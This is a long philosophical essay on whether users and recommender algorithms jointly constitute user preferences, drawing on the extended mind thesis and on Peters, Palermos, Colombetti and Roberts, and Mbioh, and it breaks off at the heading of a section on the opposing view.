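# Whether recommender systems and users jointly constitute user preferences

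## How a recommendation loop works and what it means to constitute a preference

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, based mostly on records of behaviour. Recommenders pick the next video on YouTube, the posts in a Facebook feed, the songs Spotify suggests and the films at the top of a Netflix page, and billions of people use one every day. The company or person that runs the system, called the operator, sets its objective. The system and its users form a feedback loop, in which people respond to what the system shows them and their responses become new data that change what it shows next.

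The loop may well affect what people want, but philosophers who agree on that can still disagree about how to describe it. On the external-cause view, a user's wants belong to the user alone, and the algorithm influences or supports them from outside, as an advertisement or a well-read friend might. On the joint-constitution view, the user and the algorithm together make up the user's wanting, or at least the process of working out what the user wants. The joint-constitution view sounds odd when stated this simply, and stating it properly takes some philosophy of mind.

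Suppose Nora opens a streaming app at nine in the evening with no idea what to watch. She scrolls past some baking shows, watches forty minutes of a Korean thriller, and then finds a row of others on the home page. By ten she wants Korean thrillers. She would be annoyed to get anything else, and she plans to look for another one tomorrow. What did the app have to do with her wanting them?

### From catalogue to screen

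Platforms keep the details of their recommenders secret, but *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes their common four-stage design, based on company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents.

First, automated moderation filters remove items that break the law or the platform's policies, or flag them for a later stage to rank lower. These filters typically work the same way for Nora as for every other user.

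Candidate generation then cuts the catalogue, which may contain millions of items on a large platform, to roughly 500 that might interest her. On some social networks, the candidates are mostly recent posts from accounts the user follows. Netflix users don't follow accounts, and recommenders of that kind typically select candidates with a smaller version of the ranking model that needs less computation. This step removes most of what Nora could have watched, and she never learns which items it removed.

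Ranking gives each remaining item a score and sorts the items by it. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical study of recommenders and authenticity, quotes a simplified version of the formula:

Value = 1 · Pr(like) + 3 · Pr(comment) + 10 · Pr(share) + 4 · (expected dwell time) − 6 · Pr(fake account) − 7 · Pr(low-quality news) − 10 · Pr(clickbait)

Pr(like) is the predicted probability that this user will like this item if the app shows it, and the terms for comments and shares are defined the same way. Dwell time is how long the user spends on the item. The first four terms measure engagement, and the last three lower the score of items that probably belong to a category the operator wants to suppress.

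The score combines predictions about Nora with weights that express how much the operator values each reaction. The predictions come from machine-learning models, which engineers train on past engagement and judge by their accuracy. Thorburn and colleagues report that YouTube favours watch time, while TikTok favours retention and time in the app. Some operators let an algorithm choose the weights to maximise retention. Operators also revise the weights, for example when designers enlarge the like button, because people then press it more readily and a like becomes weaker evidence of value.

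Re-ranking, the last stage, evaluates the list as a whole. Ranking scores each item separately, so the top of the list can fill up with near-copies of one thing. Instagram's Explore page, for example, penalizes successive posts from the same account. The set of items the user sees after re-ranking is called the slate.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) lists the same stages and says more bluntly that their purpose is to find the items that best serve the platform's goals. It adds that a varied set of recommendations may slightly reduce engagement in the short term but still serve the platform by keeping the user over the long term.

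### How one click changes the next ranking

The formula describes social feeds, and a streaming service would use other terms, but its structure is good enough for Nora's case. This example uses invented numbers, leaves out comments and penalties, and measures dwell time in hours. At nine o'clock the model predicts a 10 per cent chance that Nora will like a certain baking show, a 1 per cent chance that she will share it, and 0.3 hours of viewing. The show scores 0.10 + 0.10 + 1.20 = 1.40. For a Korean thriller the predictions are 5 per cent, 1 per cent and 0.2 hours, which gives 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.80 = 0.95. Baking shows therefore rank higher, and the thriller reaches her screen only because re-ranking breaks up a row of them.

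Nora watches the Korean thriller for forty minutes, which adds a long view to her history. For the next such title, the predictions rise to, say, 12 per cent, 2 per cent and 0.5 hours. The score becomes 0.12 + 0.20 + 2.00 = 2.32, well ahead of the baking. One new entry in her history was enough to raise the score; the operator has not changed the weights, and the engineers need not have retrained the model. The new slate gives Nora several more chances to add similar entries.

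The loop also includes other people. Following the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Brown describes the core ranking question as how similar users engaged with similar items. Demographic details and social connections help determine which users count as similar, but behavioural history matters most. So the thriller's opening score of 0.95 reflected what strangers with viewing records like Nora's had done, and her forty minutes will affect what the app offers them. The groupings need not match any category that people use. A recent purchase of a novelty sweater may be more useful to a recommender than age or gender. Nora describes what she wants as "Korean thrillers", but the model may contain nothing that corresponds to that description.

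The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes a wider system in which platform designers, users and content creators all adjust to effects that none of them produces alone.

### Three accounts of a preference

Whether any of this machinery could be part of a preference depends on what a preference is, and there are at least three accounts of that.

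The most familiar account treats a preference as an inner mental state. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, define mentalism as the view that the preferences and beliefs social science refers to are real phenomena and more than a shorthand for behaviour. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, describes the philosopher Daniel Hausman's demanding version, in which a preference is a total comparative evaluation, a ranking of one option above another that takes everything relevant into account. Nora had probably not ranked Korean thrillers against the alternatives in this way at nine o'clock, but she may have by ten.

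The word "inner" can mislead, though, because many mentalists are functionalists. They hold that a state is a preference because of its causal role, meaning what causes it, how it combines with beliefs and what actions it leads to. Beck points out that a functionalist can identify a state by its role without knowing in detail what it is made of, how it is organized or where it is. The joint-constitution view will try to use this point to argue that if a state's role makes it a preference, something outside the skull might fill part of that role.

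On a second account, a preference is a disposition, a standing tendency to choose in certain ways given certain beliefs. Sugar is soluble even when dry, and a person can likewise have a disposition that nothing has yet triggered. Guala, in *Preferences*, defends this account and adds that quite different mechanisms can underlie the same disposition. His examples include committees as well as individuals, since group deliberation and one person's psychology can both produce circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). Committees show that a preference need not have its basis in a single brain. But a committee's preference may not be the preference of any of its members, so Nora and her app, treated as one chooser, might favour thrillers in some sense without that settling what Nora favours.

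Alternatively, a preference may just be a pattern of choices. This is the strongest form of revealed preference theory, which descends from work the economist Paul Samuelson published in 1938. On this account, "Nora prefers thrillers to baking shows" means only that she would choose a thriller in some circumstances where a baking show was available.

Philosophers have mostly rejected the pattern account, and Beck reviews the two main reasons. First, choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. For example, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because he mistakes it for avocado cream, and anyone who infers that he likes wasabi will predict his next meal badly. In a similar example from Guala, two people go to the same pizzeria, one because he likes it best and the other because he believes his favourite is closed. Second, people cite preferences as causes of choices, but if a preference simply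 is the choosing, then "she chose it because she preferred it" means "she chose it because she chose it".

Another drawback of the pattern account is that it gives the algorithm a share in Nora's preferences merely because the app composes the menus she chooses from. A shopkeeper who arranges a shelf also helps produce a pattern of purchases, but hardly anyone would conclude that the shopkeeper is part of what the customers want.

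Recommender research does not settle on one of these accounts. Sadhukhan, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past*, estimate "underlying preferences" from repeated choices, assuming that people are more likely to repeat choices they have made more often or more intensely. They adapt a model of how ants choose a path. *MTRec* (2025) is closer to mentalism. It assumes a "mental reward", a hidden quantity that summarises the user's satisfaction with an item, and tries to infer it from behaviour. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate, even though its usual justification is that it gives people what they prefer.

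### Wanting to want

People also have desires about their own desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as Nora's desire for another episode, from second-order desires, such as a desire to prefer being asleep by eleven. Brown gives the example of a lawyer who took up law to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to turn up every day, but she does not endorse that desire and wishes she wanted to be a painter instead.

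A person's preferences and their preferences about those preferences can combine in any way. Ashton and Franklin (2022) set out the combinations in a grid. A person who likes a film and is glad to like it has a "righteous pleasure", while one who likes it but wishes they didn't has a guilty pleasure. Dislikes divide in the same way. They use the grid to argue that knowing a recommender changed someone's tastes isn't enough to tell whether its influence was good or bad, because the person may welcome the change. We also need to know the person's preferences about their preferences. For example, the app has helped Nora if she is pleased to have discovered Korean cinema, but not if she had resolved to give up late-night television, even though the sequence of clicks may be identical in both cases.

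Endorsing a desire is different from constituting it, but the two are easy to confuse because the word "constitute" comes up in discussions of both. Frankfurt wrote that a person who identifies with a desire thereby "constitutes himself", and Brown says that we constitute ourselves partly through other people's recommendations. That claim concerns how a self takes shape over a lifetime. A friend's advice can help make Nora who she is without the friend being part of any of her desires.

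### Causing and constituting

To constitute something is to make up all or part of it, which is different from causing it. An oven causes a loaf of bread to exist, but the loaf no longer depends on the oven once it is baked. Flour is part of what the loaf consists of, so removing the flour would leave no loaf.

The difference between causing something and constituting it is obvious with a loaf, but harder to see when two things keep acting on each other. When a man walks a dog on a lead, the dog pulls and the man speeds up, then the man stops and the dog turns back. Neither one's movements make sense without the other's. This is causal coupling, in which each affects the other but they remain two animals. Two coupled things can jointly constitute some things and not others. The walk consists of what both the man and the dog do, but the dog's urge to reach the hedge is no part of the man,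 however hard the dog pulls.

Nora and her app are coupled in this sense, so the existence of the feedback loop does not show which of the two views is right. That depends on whether her want is more like the urge or the walk.

### Otto's notebook

The best-known argument that things outside the body can be part of a mind comes from Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*. They begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in imagination, which takes about a second, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 300 milliseconds including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so pressing it replaces some of the imagining they would otherwise do. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as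 the computer does. Most people would count the implant's rotation as thinking, and it is hard to see why the button's rotation should not count too.

Clark and Chalmers conclude that when a part of the world functions as a process we would readily call cognitive if it happened in the head, that part of the world is part of the cognitive process. Philosophers now call this the parity principle. Under this principle, being outside the head is not in itself a reason to exclude something from a cognitive process, and the outside part does not have to resemble brain tissue.

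Clark and Chalmers partly accept the objection that a person carries real cognition everywhere, whereas buttons and calculators come and go. They conclude that the coupling between person and tool must be reliable. It need not be unbreakable, since brains also lose capacities temporarily, during sleep or drunkenness.

So far the argument concerns only processing. Clark and Chalmers note that someone could accept all of it and still hold that mental states proper, such as beliefs and desires, are internal. They respond with the story of Inga and Otto. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears of the exhibition, looks up the address, and goes. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she searched her memory.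 Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. They then imagine a twin who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but whose notebook mistakenly lists 51st Street. The twin walks to 51st Street, and Clark and Chalmers hold that he and Otto have different beliefs.

Not every notebook qualifies. Four features make Otto's a clear case:

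- It is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it where it would be relevant.
- The information is directly available, without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is there because he did.

Clark and Chalmers regard the first three conditions as crucial but call the status of the past-endorsement condition arguable, since a person might acquire beliefs subliminally. The case for an extended belief is weaker when these features are less present. In 1998 they thought the internet would probably fail several of the conditions, except for someone who was unusually reliant on computers, skilled at using them and trusting of them.

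Almost all of this is about belief. Extended desire appears once, in a parenthesis: a waiter at a favourite restaurant might hold one's beliefs about one's favourite meals, and this "might even be construed as a case of extended desire". The waiter is more like Nora's app than the notebook is, because he too has watched somebody choose. But he remembers meals the diner already favours, whereas Nora had no favourite at nine o'clock. Applying the argument to her therefore takes more than replacing Otto's notebook with a phone.

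### Four claims about the loop

People who say that an algorithm "shapes" or "knows" what someone wants may have any of four things in mind.

1. The loop reveals what Nora wants. She had a taste for Korean thrillers all along, and the app brought it to light.
2. The loop changes what Nora wants. She had no such taste at nine, and the app's selections gave her one.
3. The loop is part of the process by which Nora works out what she wants. Some of the searching, comparing and narrowing down that she might have done in her head takes place in the exchange between her and the app.
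4. The loop is part of the want itself. Her wanting thrillers at ten o'clock consists partly in the state of the recommender, or in the continuing exchange between them.

The claim that a recommender reveals a user's preferences assumes that the user already has them and that choices are good evidence of them. *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, denies that we can learn what people want by watching their choices. An example that Beck takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma shows one reason. A woman drinks coffee on ordinary days and tea before important meetings, when she wants steady nerves. Anyone who observes her only on ordinary days will conclude that she simply prefers coffee, and every observation will fit that conclusion. A streaming app's evidence is limited in the same way, because it records Nora's choices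 only when she has sat down to stream.

Both sides can accept that a feed changes a person's tastes, because this is a causal claim. Without a further reason to think the feed partly constitutes those tastes, even a large effect is only causal, just as an oven bakes a loaf without becoming part of it.

Some engineers now design for something like the claim about working out. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that software agents should help people construct preferences as well as elicit them. In its test, a simulated shopper starts without opinions on many of a product's features and forms them during a conversation of up to five turns. The shopper then picks an item, and the test scores shopper and agent as a team. Frontier language models did poorly at helping, even though the simulated users never forgot or revised a preference. This design does not amount to joint constitution, however.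 The benchmark fixes the right product in advance, so the shopper forms opinions about the features of a predetermined target. The joint score also measures how well the two parties do together without showing that they make up a single process.

A recommendation loop can be part of how someone works out what they want without being part of the want itself. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper may well be thinking partly with the pencil, and may then remember the answer for years without it. This is why Clark and Chalmers, having used Tetris to argue for extended processing, still needed Otto to argue for extended belief. The joint-constitution view therefore has a modest form, on which the loop is part of working out what one wants, and a strong form, on which it is part of the want. The two sides disagree over these two claims, both of which the external-cause view rejects.

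## The case that user and algorithm form one system

### Extended desire before recommenders

Clark and Chalmers ask whether one person's mental states could consist partly of another person's, and they see no reason why not. In an unusually interdependent couple, they suggest, one partner's beliefs might do for the other what the notebook does for Otto. The important conditions are a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility, and a person might meet them with an accountant or a waiter in only one domain. The waiter, for example, might hold part of a diner's desires.

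In Clark and Chalmers's example, the waiter stores the diner's *beliefs* about his favourite meals. They add only that this could perhaps be construed as extended desire, a reading that needs some defence. A diner who has forgotten how much he loves the sea bass may still love it. The waiter who reminds him supplies the knowledge, but it is much less clear that the waiter supplies any of the love. Since a person can want something without knowing that he wants it, showing that his knowledge extends to the waiter does not automatically show that his desire does too.

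Chalmers returned to the idea in his 2008 foreword to Clark's book *Supersizing the Mind*. He wrote that his iPhone harboured his desires, because he called up a memo listing his favourite dishes when ordering at a local restaurant. *Extending the extended mind* (Colombetti and Roberts, 2014) quotes another passing remark from the foreword, in which Chalmers raises the possibility of extended desires, reasoning, perception, imagination and emotions and finds "something to be said for each of these".

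A recommender's list changes with the user's reactions, whereas the memo, a list Chalmers typed himself, stays the same whether or not he likes his dinner. The fullest argument for treating user and recommender as one system relies on this difference.

### Choosing dinner and choosing a film

Peters (2022) makes that argument in *Reclaiming Control* as part of a wider one about mindreading, the psychologists' term for attributing mental states to someone to predict, explain or influence what they do. People mostly read the minds of others, but can also read their own.

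Peters begins with an example that involves no computer. A diner looks at a menu and wonders what she wants. She recalls what she has chosen in similar restaurants, pictures some of the dishes, notices how she feels about each one, and concludes that she would probably like a particular dish.

His next premise is that people sometimes use this process to find out what they want, as well as to choose. He cites psychological research suggesting that people often can't directly introspect their desires. Instead, they learn what they want by unknowingly interpreting their own behaviour, including their reactions to things they imagine. Someone might discover that she fancies a colleague by noticing how nervous she gets around him. If the diner learns what she wants in a similar way, she is reading her own mind.

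Peters then describes the same process on a website. People often open Netflix or Amazon without knowing what they want, as Nora did, and rely on the software to help them find out. As they respond to its suggestions, the suggestions gradually narrow. According to Peters, neither the system nor the user knows at the start what the user wants, and both "learn about (and shape) it" as they go.

Peters also needs the user to form a view about her own mind, because clicking alone isn't mindreading. He argues that when a user settles on an item, she generally takes it to be something she wants. She came to the site asking "What do I want to watch?", so it would be strange if, on pressing "confirm", she thought of the film merely as something she was disposed to click on. She therefore implicitly attributes a desire to herself. The software doesn't need a concept of desire, because the user does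 the mindreading.

The last step applies the parity principle. The exchange between user and website plays the same role as the diner's imagining and reacting in the restaurant. Everyone would count that as the diner's own mindreading, so the exchange with the website should count as the user's.

In the restaurant, the diner imagines dishes and responds to them with feelings. On the website, the recommender does much of the proposing, but the feelings are still Nora's, so it takes over at most one half of the process. This need not be a problem for Peters's argument, since a Tetris button also takes over only the rotating. Clark and Chalmers call acts like pressing that button "epistemic actions", meaning acts that change the world in order to help someone think, and they say that rearranging Scrabble tiles on the rack is part of thought. If Nora opened a thriller for two minutes just to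 find out whether she was in the mood for one, her click would be an epistemic action too.

But the menu in the restaurant example also suggests dishes, and hardly anyone would call it part of the diner's mind. The relevant difference must be that the menu stays the same while she deliberates, whereas Nora's home page changes in response to her. The argument therefore depends mostly on the feedback loop.

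### The five conditions

Peters tests the exchange against five conditions that defenders of extended cognition commonly use. He applies them to website users as follows.

1. **Parity.** The outside process must work like one that we would call cognitive if it happened in the head. The exchange with the website works like the diner's imagining.
2. **Reliable availability and regular use.** Personalised sites are there whenever people want them, and many people use one every day.
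3. **Automatic endorsement.** Users generally trust the systems, which exist to work out what a user wants.
4. **Easy access.** A laptop or a phone is enough.
5. **Continuous two-way interaction.** The user's behaviour changes the recommendations, and the recommendations change her behaviour.

Peters's five conditions differ slightly from the features that made Otto's notebook a clear case. They omit the requirement that Otto consciously endorsed the information in the past, which Colombetti and Roberts note that Clark later dropped. They add continuous interaction, which Peters values partly because it limits what counts as part of the mind. A public library, for example, is reliable and easy to use, but nobody is in a continuous feedback loop with one. Peters uses the five conditions as a guide and doesn't claim that all are necessary. Some philosophers treat continuous interaction as sufficient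 by itself.

The criterion of automatic endorsement fits worst. Otto reads "53rd Street" and believes it, whereas Nora scrolled past several baking shows before stopping at anything. A user who rejects most of what a system offers isn't endorsing its output automatically, however much she trusts it in general. Peters could reply that the diner also rejects most of the dishes she pictures, and nobody concludes that her imagination lies outside her mind. That seems right, but it suggests that automatic endorsement is the wrong test for this kind of process.

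Colombetti and Roberts note that defenders of the extended mind have two separate arguments, one for standing states, such as Otto's belief about the museum, and one for processes that unfold over minutes, such as doing a sum on paper. The argument about states requires constancy, easy access and automatic endorsement. The argument about processes relies instead on coupling and on what Clark calls a self-stimulating loop, in which a thinker puts something into the world and then uses it as material for the next step.

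Clark's model for such a loop is a turbocharged engine. Exhaust drives a turbine, which drives a compressor that forces air into the engine, and the engine then produces more power than an ordinary one of the same capacity. We naturally count the turbine as part of what generates the power, even though it runs on the engine's waste. A person sketching a building does something similar when she draws a line, looks at it, and draws the next line in response. Nora's clicks shape the next home page she sees, so her evening has at least the general form of a self-stimulating loop.

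Clark, however, also requires that something be selected or maintained to support thinking before it counts as part of that thinking. The sound of rain on a window may happen to help someone think, but he regards it as mere backdrop because nothing selected or maintained it for that purpose. He is more willing to count the rain as part of a robot's thinking if the robot was designed to time its operations by the drops. Engineers do maintain recommenders for a purpose, which Peters describes as working out what users want by influencing them as well as responding to them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute instead describes recommenders as finding the items that best serve the platform's goals. If the Institute is right, Clark's requirement gives Peters less support than he needs, because the loop's designers did not build it mainly to help Nora think.

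### Two arguments from the telescope

Two things can form a loop and still be separate, like the man and the dog on the lead. Critics of the extended mind raise this objection to every argument from coupling, and Peters answers it with two arguments from the philosopher Orestis Palermos. In *Loops, Constitution, and Cognitive Extension* (2013), Palermos argues that several disputes about extended cognition persist because nobody has supplied a principled criterion for when one thing helps constitute another. He proposes continuous mutual interaction as that criterion.

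His example, as Peters reports it, is an astronomer at a telescope. She repositions it and adjusts the lens, and shapes appear that don't yet depict anything in particular. What she sees next depends on her next adjustment, and she continues until a planet or a comet comes into view.

Palermos argues, first, that some properties belong only to the whole system. Neither the astronomer nor the telescope could produce the observation alone, so we have to attribute it to a larger system that includes both. In Nora's case, that property is the successful search. She would not have arrived at Korean thrillers without the app's proposals, and the app could not have narrowed its proposals without her responses.

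The other argument concerns inputs and outputs. We can say that two things merely affect each other only if we can identify what passes from one to the other. But the shapes on the lens result partly from the astronomer's own adjustments, so they are not simply an input from outside. Her adjustments depend partly on how blurred the image was, so they are not simply her output. Palermos concludes that the astronomer and the telescope are parts of one system, because we cannot divide what passes between them into one side's inputs and the other side's outputs.

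Peters applies this to recommendations. What a user sees depends partly on her earlier behaviour, and how she responds depends partly on how the algorithm works and on the operator's goals. Nora's second thriller ranked high because she had watched the first, and she had watched the first because re-ranking had moved it up the page.

The argument about whole-system properties shows only that the user and algorithm share an activity. Two people moving a piano down a staircase do something neither could do alone, so the carrying belongs to both of them. It does not follow that the pair has a mind, or that either person's wish to finish the job belongs to the pair. Peters needs parity to show that the shared activity is mental, and he needs Nora's question about what she wants in order to show that the activity is hers.

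The argument about inputs and outputs would establish more if it succeeded, because it would mean that user and algorithm don't make separate contributions at all. It is also more open to objection, because it depends on whether their contributions really can't be separated, which is a question about how recommenders work as much as about minds.

### Nigel's search

Peters has applied the same reasoning to belief. His blog post *Extended confirmation bias* (Cardiff University, 2022) concerns people's tendency to look for information that supports what they already favour and to ignore the rest. He imagines Nigel, a British student who supports Brexit and uses the same laptop for research, news and entertainment. Nigel has never changed his cookie settings. One day he goes to YouTube to find out whether Brexit will benefit British universities.

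YouTube's algorithms have inferred Nigel's sympathies from his past browsing. They pick out videos that suit those sympathies and leave out the rest. He unintentionally clicks mostly on those that support his hopeful view. If the videos had appeared in no particular order and Nigel had done all the filtering in his head, we would call this confirmation bias. Peters says that since the algorithms now do some of the filtering, the bias extends into them.

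He considers the objection that the filtering isn't really Nigel's because other people, such as the site's operators, also influence it. He replies with both of Palermos's arguments, that the skewed search belongs to Nigel, the laptop and the algorithms as a whole, and that nobody can cleanly separate the causes on one side from the effects on the other.

Nigel is an invented character, so his case illustrates the argument but provides no evidence about how people search. It shows that the extended part of a mind may be a fault, which makes the view less flattering to technology than the examples of notebooks and telescopes suggest. It also shows that the argument doesn't depend on the user starting out undecided. Nora has no idea what she wants, but Nigel already prefers Brexit, and the algorithms detect and act on that preference. Peters places the biased searching, but not the preference,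 partly in the algorithms.

### How far the argument goes

The same argument can apply to the operator. Peters compares an online bookshop with an old-fashioned bookseller who reads her customers' minds by keeping notes on them, sorting them into groups, and inferring from the group what a new customer would enjoy. An operator does this with software, repeatedly checking the software's output against user data and adjusting it. Peters concludes that the recommender is often part of the operator's mindreading, and he extends this to companies by treating a team of engineers and managers as a group that thinks together.

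If he is right on both counts, a single recommender can be part of how Nora works out what she wants and part of how the company works out what she wants. The phrase "one system" is therefore a little misleading, because there would be two overlapping systems that share some software. Nora's system would include a component that someone else continually adjusts for their own reasons.

Peters argues that anyone who accepts the usual conditions for extended cognition should also accept extended mindreading, but he does not defend the extended mind thesis itself. A reader who thinks Otto's belief is in Otto's head therefore has no reason to accept his conclusion. Peters does suggest that the view's practical benefits for users' autonomy and privacy count in its favour. These benefits might give people a reason to adopt a way of speaking, but they don't show that the view is true.

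Clark still defends the general view in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He writes that humans by nature build hybrid thinking systems that fluidly incorporate non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how we think about both the threats and the promises of AI. This supports the background assumption that people routinely think with tools, but leaves open whether any particular tool, such as a video recommender, has become part of anyone's thinking. Applying the claim to what people want would also take further argument.

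Peters argues that the *process* of reading one's own mind extends into the algorithm, which is the modest form of the joint-constitution view. His conclusion does not extend to wanting either. The desire that Nora reads might still be entirely hers, just as a telescope may be part of how an astronomer observes a comet without being part of the comet.

The comparison with the comet is slightly unfair to Peters, because he says that the interaction shapes the desire as well as revealing it, and telescopes don't shape comets. He adds in a note that people commonly settle what they want through practical reasoning, so the argument may equally support extended decision making. Suppose Nora and the app together decide on thrillers, and this decision first creates her want. The want would have an extended origin, but it could still end up stored wholly in Nora's head, because a want's origin is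 different from what it consists in, as with the loaf and the oven.

### From the process to the want

Showing that the want itself, and not only the process that forms it, extends across user and algorithm requires an argument about mental states, like the one about Otto's notebook. The closest model is Colombetti and Roberts's case for extended emotional dispositions. They point out that in the original story only Otto's belief extends into the notebook, while his desire to see the exhibition appears to stay inside him. They ask whether feelings and tempers must stay inside too.

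Colombetti and Roberts's main example is Eve, who resents her parents. She records in her diary things they do that anger her, such as never appreciating her achievements, and she sometimes rereads the entries. Rereading them revives her resentment, even when she hardly sees her parents and is otherwise content. Without the diary she might forget the grievances and think of her parents more warmly. Colombetti and Roberts conclude that anyone who accepts the extended mind should count the diary as part of what realises Eve's standing resentment. If she were disposed to go over the same grievances purely because of what was in her head, nobody would hesitate to call her resentful.

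They treat temperament similarly. Reinier is a melancholic man who compiles a notebook of cheerful sayings and records of his successes and consults it whenever his mood starts to sink. After some practice, he is cheerful more often. In their view, the notebook is now part of the basis of his cheerful temperament.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny had already objected that this could not work for desires. He found it hard to imagine Otto keeping his preferences in a notebook, since people feel wants and longings in the body. The notebook might be a cue that gives Otto better access to his wants, but it couldn't replace them. Colombetti and Roberts reply that the notebook itself doesn't have to feel anything. Under the parity principle, the comparison is between the whole system, person and notebook together, and an ordinary person's inner state, and the notebook can contribute to that system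 without resembling what is inside the person.

They also consider the objection that all these cases are really about belief. Perhaps the diary stores Eve's belief that her parents treated her badly, and the resentment that follows is internal. They answer by changing the examples so that the objects store no beliefs. Eve's diary could contain evocative pictures, and Reinier could rely on a stress ball. This helps the case for recommenders, since a row of thumbnails is also more like a set of pictures than a statement about what Nora likes.

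The best argument for the strong form goes roughly like this. Suppose that after three months Nora watches a Korean thriller most evenings, but she never thinks about them during the day and couldn't name a director. When the app is down, she reads a novel and doesn't miss them. When she opens the app, the row of thrillers revives her interest and she picks one, which keeps the row in place. Together, Nora and the app reliably seek out thrillers, choose them over other things and return to them after interruptions. Now suppose that her brain played the row's role instead, so that scenes from such films came to mind at nine every evening and made her want to watch another. We would say without hesitation that she had a standing taste for Korean thrillers. The argument concludes that because the recommender plays the same role, its record of her viewing is part of her taste.

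The argument that user and algorithm form one system assumes that a preference is a disposition, or at least a state that we identify by its causal role. Hausman instead defines a preference as a total comparative evaluation. The argument has little force on his account, because a row of thumbnails doesn't evaluate anything.

Alfano and Skorburg, in *The Embedded and Extended Character Hypotheses*, offer a second way to take this step. They combine the idea of the extended mind with a challenge to the study of virtue, based on evidence from social psychology that people's behavior varies with their situation more than words like "honest" or "kind" suggest. According to Peters, they hold that when ongoing feedback loops tie a person closely enough to her social environment, that environment becomes part of her character, for better or worse. Because character includes patterns of motivation,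 their view could easily extend to what a person wants.

It also fits Colombetti and Roberts's suggestion that some traits are local. A commuter who always wears headphones may be unfriendly on the bus, and the headphones may be part of that trait. Nora's taste might be local too. She likes Korean thrillers on the app, and there may be no fact about whether she likes them in general.

Two difficulties remain even for someone who accepts the example of Eve and her diary. Eve wrote her entries herself, and they record grievances she felt. Nora wrote none of her viewing record; a company compiled it and chose the weights that convert it into a row of thumbnails.

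Adapting Clark and Chalmers's story of Otto's twin raises the other difficulty. Imagine two Noras who are identical in body and brain and have identical three-month histories, except that last night the operator of one app replaced the Korean row with a Danish one. Neither has opened her app since. If the recommender is part of the taste, the two women may already want different things. Most people would find it more natural to say that they want the same thing, perhaps something tense with subtitles, and are about to see different offers. Clark and Chalmers could defend their verdict on Otto as the simpler explanation, since mentioning the notebook every time he acts on an address would be pointless. But an explanation of why the two Noras have different evenings has to mention the operator's change.

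The strong form is therefore most plausible for users whose taste would lapse without the app, and least plausible for Nora on the first evening, when by ten o'clock she was already planning to look for another thriller the next day.

### Agency between user and platform

The arguments so far start with a person's mind and ask whether it extends further than we thought. Mbioh (2025) rejects that starting point in *Beyond possessive agency*, a paper about British and European law on online platforms. He says the law treats agency, the capacity to act and decide, as something each individual possesses and brings to the platform. He makes the same criticism of two familiar explanations of why people stay on TikTok and YouTube. One is that the platforms reflect users' existing biases back at them, and the other is that they exploit an inner craving for unpredictable rewards. Both explanations,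 he argues, attribute the behaviour to something the user already had.

Mbioh applies the feminist theorist Karen Barad's concept of "intra-action" to recommendations. The word "interaction" suggests that two things exist separately and then affect each other, whereas in "intra-action" the relation comes first and the two parties take shape within it. On this view, agency arises between the parties and belongs to neither. Mbioh writes that the user "does not so much act as they intra-act". The feeling of being drawn to the next video arises where user and platform meet, rather than from an intention inside the user or from the platform alone.

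Mbioh also borrows Barad's image of diffraction, in which overlapping waves form a pattern that none of them contained. He thinks a personalised feed is more like this than like the mirror many people imagine. Past data, the algorithm's weights, the user's preferences and the platform's goals combine into something new.

Mbioh's claim differs from Peters's, though both say that user and algorithm cannot be separated. In Peters's argument, the extended process belongs to Nora. It is her mindreading, partly carried out by software, just as the notebook holds Otto's belief and nobody else's. Mbioh's relational agency does not belong to anyone. He would not say that Nora has grown to include the app, because that would still treat agency as a possession and only give her more of it. He also does not need parity, trust or easy access, which are all tests for whether an outside thing has become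 part of a mind that already exists.

Without those tests, the argument doesn't distinguish recommenders from other influences. If agency always arises from relations, as Barad holds, then it also arises between Nora and a bookshop, a friend or a television schedule. Mbioh tries to distinguish recommenders by describing how powerful they are. One technique he discusses is the multi-armed bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler facing a row of these machines must divide his coins between the one that has paid best so far and others he has yet to try. A recommender does the same with kinds of content, using viewing time as the reward. Mbioh says that such systems, trained on billions of interactions, can approach 90 per cent accuracy or better in predicting engagement, making the gap between prediction and behaviour negligible.

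This is the weakest part of his case. He explains the accuracy partly by the law of large numbers, which states that averages become more predictable as the number of observations grows. But Mbioh notes that the law doesn't work at the level of a single user. In the worked example, the model gave Nora a 12 per cent chance of liking the next thriller. If 12 out of every 100 such viewers do like it, the prediction was as good as it could be, but it still leaves open what Nora will do. Even near-perfect prediction of her choices would not show that the predictor helps make them. Someone who has been married for thirty years may predict a spouse's restaurant order nine times out of ten without having any part in choosing it.

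The relational view also explains less about preferences than about action. Mbioh describes how it feels to be drawn along by a feed and how a decision takes shape there, which fits Nora's first hour on the app fairly well. He doesn't explain what her liking for thrillers consists of the next morning, when she is on a train with her phone off. A defender of Barad could answer that the liking is still relational, and now involves the friend she is telling about the film. That answer is consistent, but it makes the recommender one relation among many, with no greater part in constituting Nora's wants than the friend has.

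## The case that the algorithm is an outside influence

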